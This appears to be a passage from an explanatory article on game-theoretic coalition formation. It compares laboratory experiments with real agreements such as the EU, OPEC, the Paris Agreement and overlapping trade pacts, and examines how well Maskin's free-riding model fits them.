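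Players were more likely to form a single coalition when they could chat, especially if they also stayed in the same group throughout. But a round ended as soon as any coalition signed an agreement, so two players who had signed could not bring in a third afterwards. Funaki's 2021 game had the same rule, and Sol's players could not reopen agreements either. These experiments therefore test models with irrevocable agreements and do not show whether renegotiation would eventually bring everyone together.

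The same ten games gave a very different result under another protocol. Nash (2008), in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, developed a method in which players cooperate by accepting another player as their agent. In the experiment that Nagel, Nash and colleagues report in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games*, three people voted for an agent, who then divided the money, and the others could not refuse the division. Shinoda and Funaki report that nearly all of these groups formed the grand coalition, compared with 31 per cent of the groups in their own experiment. They attribute the difference mainly to the protocol. The players in the earlier experiment also kept the same partners and roles throughout, so they could punish a greedy agent in later rounds.

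This comparison suggests that the worths of coalitions alone are a poor guide to which ones will form. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental Nash program*, likewise describe the mechanisms proposed for coalition formation as fragile in experiments.

Experimenters have long studied coalitions, mostly with characteristic functions. In *Experimental Games: 3-Person Quota Games*, Kahan and Rapoport counted over 200 articles in 25 years that reported data from coalition games. A few older experiments let several coalitions form at once. In *Coalition Formation in a Five-Person Market Game*, 11 groups of five students each played six such games. None of the four solutions tested fully explained the results, and the order in which coalitions formed seemed to matter.

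None of the experiments described here used Maskin's own game, in which players can free-ride and also pay each other to join a coalition. Players in Kosfeld's and Sol's experiments could free-ride but could not offer an outsider a larger share, while players in Funaki's could offer any share but had no coalition to free-ride on.

### The European Union, OPEC and the Paris Agreement

Maskin drew his examples from agreements among countries, where the stakes are higher than in experiments and members have decades to join, leave or renegotiate. But outside the laboratory, nobody knows what each country would have earned in every other coalition structure. Researchers can tell from membership figures which coalitions exist, but not whether other countries stay out in order to free-ride.

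| Agreement | Members | What members take on |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 since the United Kingdom left in 2020 | Common laws, a common court and a common trade policy |
| OPEC | 12 after Angola left in 2024 | Targets for oil output, from which some members have been exempt |
| Paris Agreement | 195 parties in 2025 | A climate target that each party chooses for itself, and regular reports |
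| World Trade Organization | 166 since 2024 | Limits on tariffs and shared trade rules |

OPEC fits Maskin's example best. When its members hold back oil, the price rises for every producer, including the United States, which produces more oil than any other country and has never joined. The other producers have not formed a rival cartel, so the market looks like one coalition and many outsiders. But since 2016, OPEC has also coordinated its output with Russia and several other producers that are not full members. A model with only insiders and outsiders leaves out this kind of partial cooperation.

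The European Union is harder to classify, because its size as a coalition depends on who counts as a player. If the players are all the countries in the world, the EU is a small coalition. But only European countries may apply, and it has grown from six founding members to include most of them. Countries such as Norway and Switzerland have stayed out for reasons that include control over their own laws, fishing and farming. Aumann and Dreze's argument about preferences that players keep out of the bargaining applies to these countries at least as well as Maskin's argument about free-riding.

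Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, even though outsiders benefit when others reduce their emissions. This is only weak evidence against Maskin, because each party chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it, so a country takes on little by joining and avoids little by staying out. Over 190 parties ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but only the industrialised ones took on binding limits, and the United States never ratified it. The number of members can therefore be misleading, since a near-universal treaty can contain a much smaller coalition of countries that have accepted demanding obligations.

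Dannenberg and colleagues found the same trade-off between participation and commitment in the laboratory. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compares coalitions that set their contributions by unanimity, a qualified majority or a simple majority. The voting rule changed how much members committed to contribute and how many joined, but made no significant difference to total welfare, so a treaty with more members is not necessarily more successful.

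Real departures also provide some evidence for a leaver's expectation that the other members will stay together. The rest of the European Union stayed together after the United Kingdom left, and OPEC carried on after Qatar, Ecuador and Angola left between 2019 and 2024. When the United States first withdrew from the Paris Agreement in 2020, no other party followed. The United States rejoined in 2021, then gave notice again in January 2025, effective a year later.

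Kosfeld's trios, by contrast, usually refused to go ahead without the fourth player. One likely reason is that they were deciding whether to start an organisation, while the members of these agreements already had one and would have lost its benefits. Governments negotiating a new treaty may be closer to Kosfeld's players. As Kosfeld and colleagues note, Australia's environment minister doubted in 2001 that the Kyoto Protocol could succeed without the United States. Australia did not ratify it until 2007, but enough other countries went ahead for it to enter into force in 2005.

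Applied work sometimes assumes a grand coalition despite such cases. *Cooperative Emissions Trading Game* makes this assumption to study international trade in emission permits, but concedes that no strong evidence supports it. The paper mentions that complicated international bargaining is costly and that some pairs of countries may be unable to cooperate for political reasons.

### Countries that belong to several agreements

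Trade policy is the clearest case of many coalitions coexisting. In early 2025, the World Trade Organization counted about 370 regional trade agreements in force. The term covers any agreement in which two or more partners give each other better terms than they give outsiders, even if the partners are on different continents.

These agreements don't fit Maskin's explanation well, because outsiders often lose from them, and his three-player theorem predicts that everyone joins in that case. The World Trade Organization could count as the nearly universal coalition the theorem predicts, but its members have since signed hundreds of further agreements, evidently because they found it easier to make larger concessions in smaller groups. Free-riding by outsiders is probably not the main reason these smaller groups formed.

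Countries also belong to several of these agreements at once. Japan is in a Pacific trade agreement with Canada, another with China, and a separate agreement with the European Union. Neither of the first two includes both Canada and China. A coalition structure has to place Japan in exactly one coalition. If that coalition includes Canada but not China, the structure omits Japan's agreement with China. If it includes both, it implies an agreement between Canada and China that does not exist.

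Heitzig's model allows a pair of players to keep their own agreement inside a wider one. The euro fits this structure, since every country that adopts it through the European Union's treaties is a member of the union. But neither of Japan's two large agreements contains the other. The same is true of the European Union and the Schengen area, within which people can travel without border checks. Schengen includes Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the union, and excludes Ireland, which is a member.

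A theorist can analyse the agreements as separate games if they cover unrelated subjects, but not if they affect one another. For example, William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries with a common carbon tax should charge tariffs on imports from countries without one. A country's payoff from staying outside the climate coalition would then depend on its trade with the members.

Maskin's own game does not specify what happens if player 2 signs separate agreements with players 1 and 3. Adding the missing cases quickly makes the model larger. Three players have five coalition structures, but there are four possible agreements among two or more of them, and any combination of these could be in force, which makes 16 cases. Four players have 15 coalition structures and 2,048 possible combinations of agreements.
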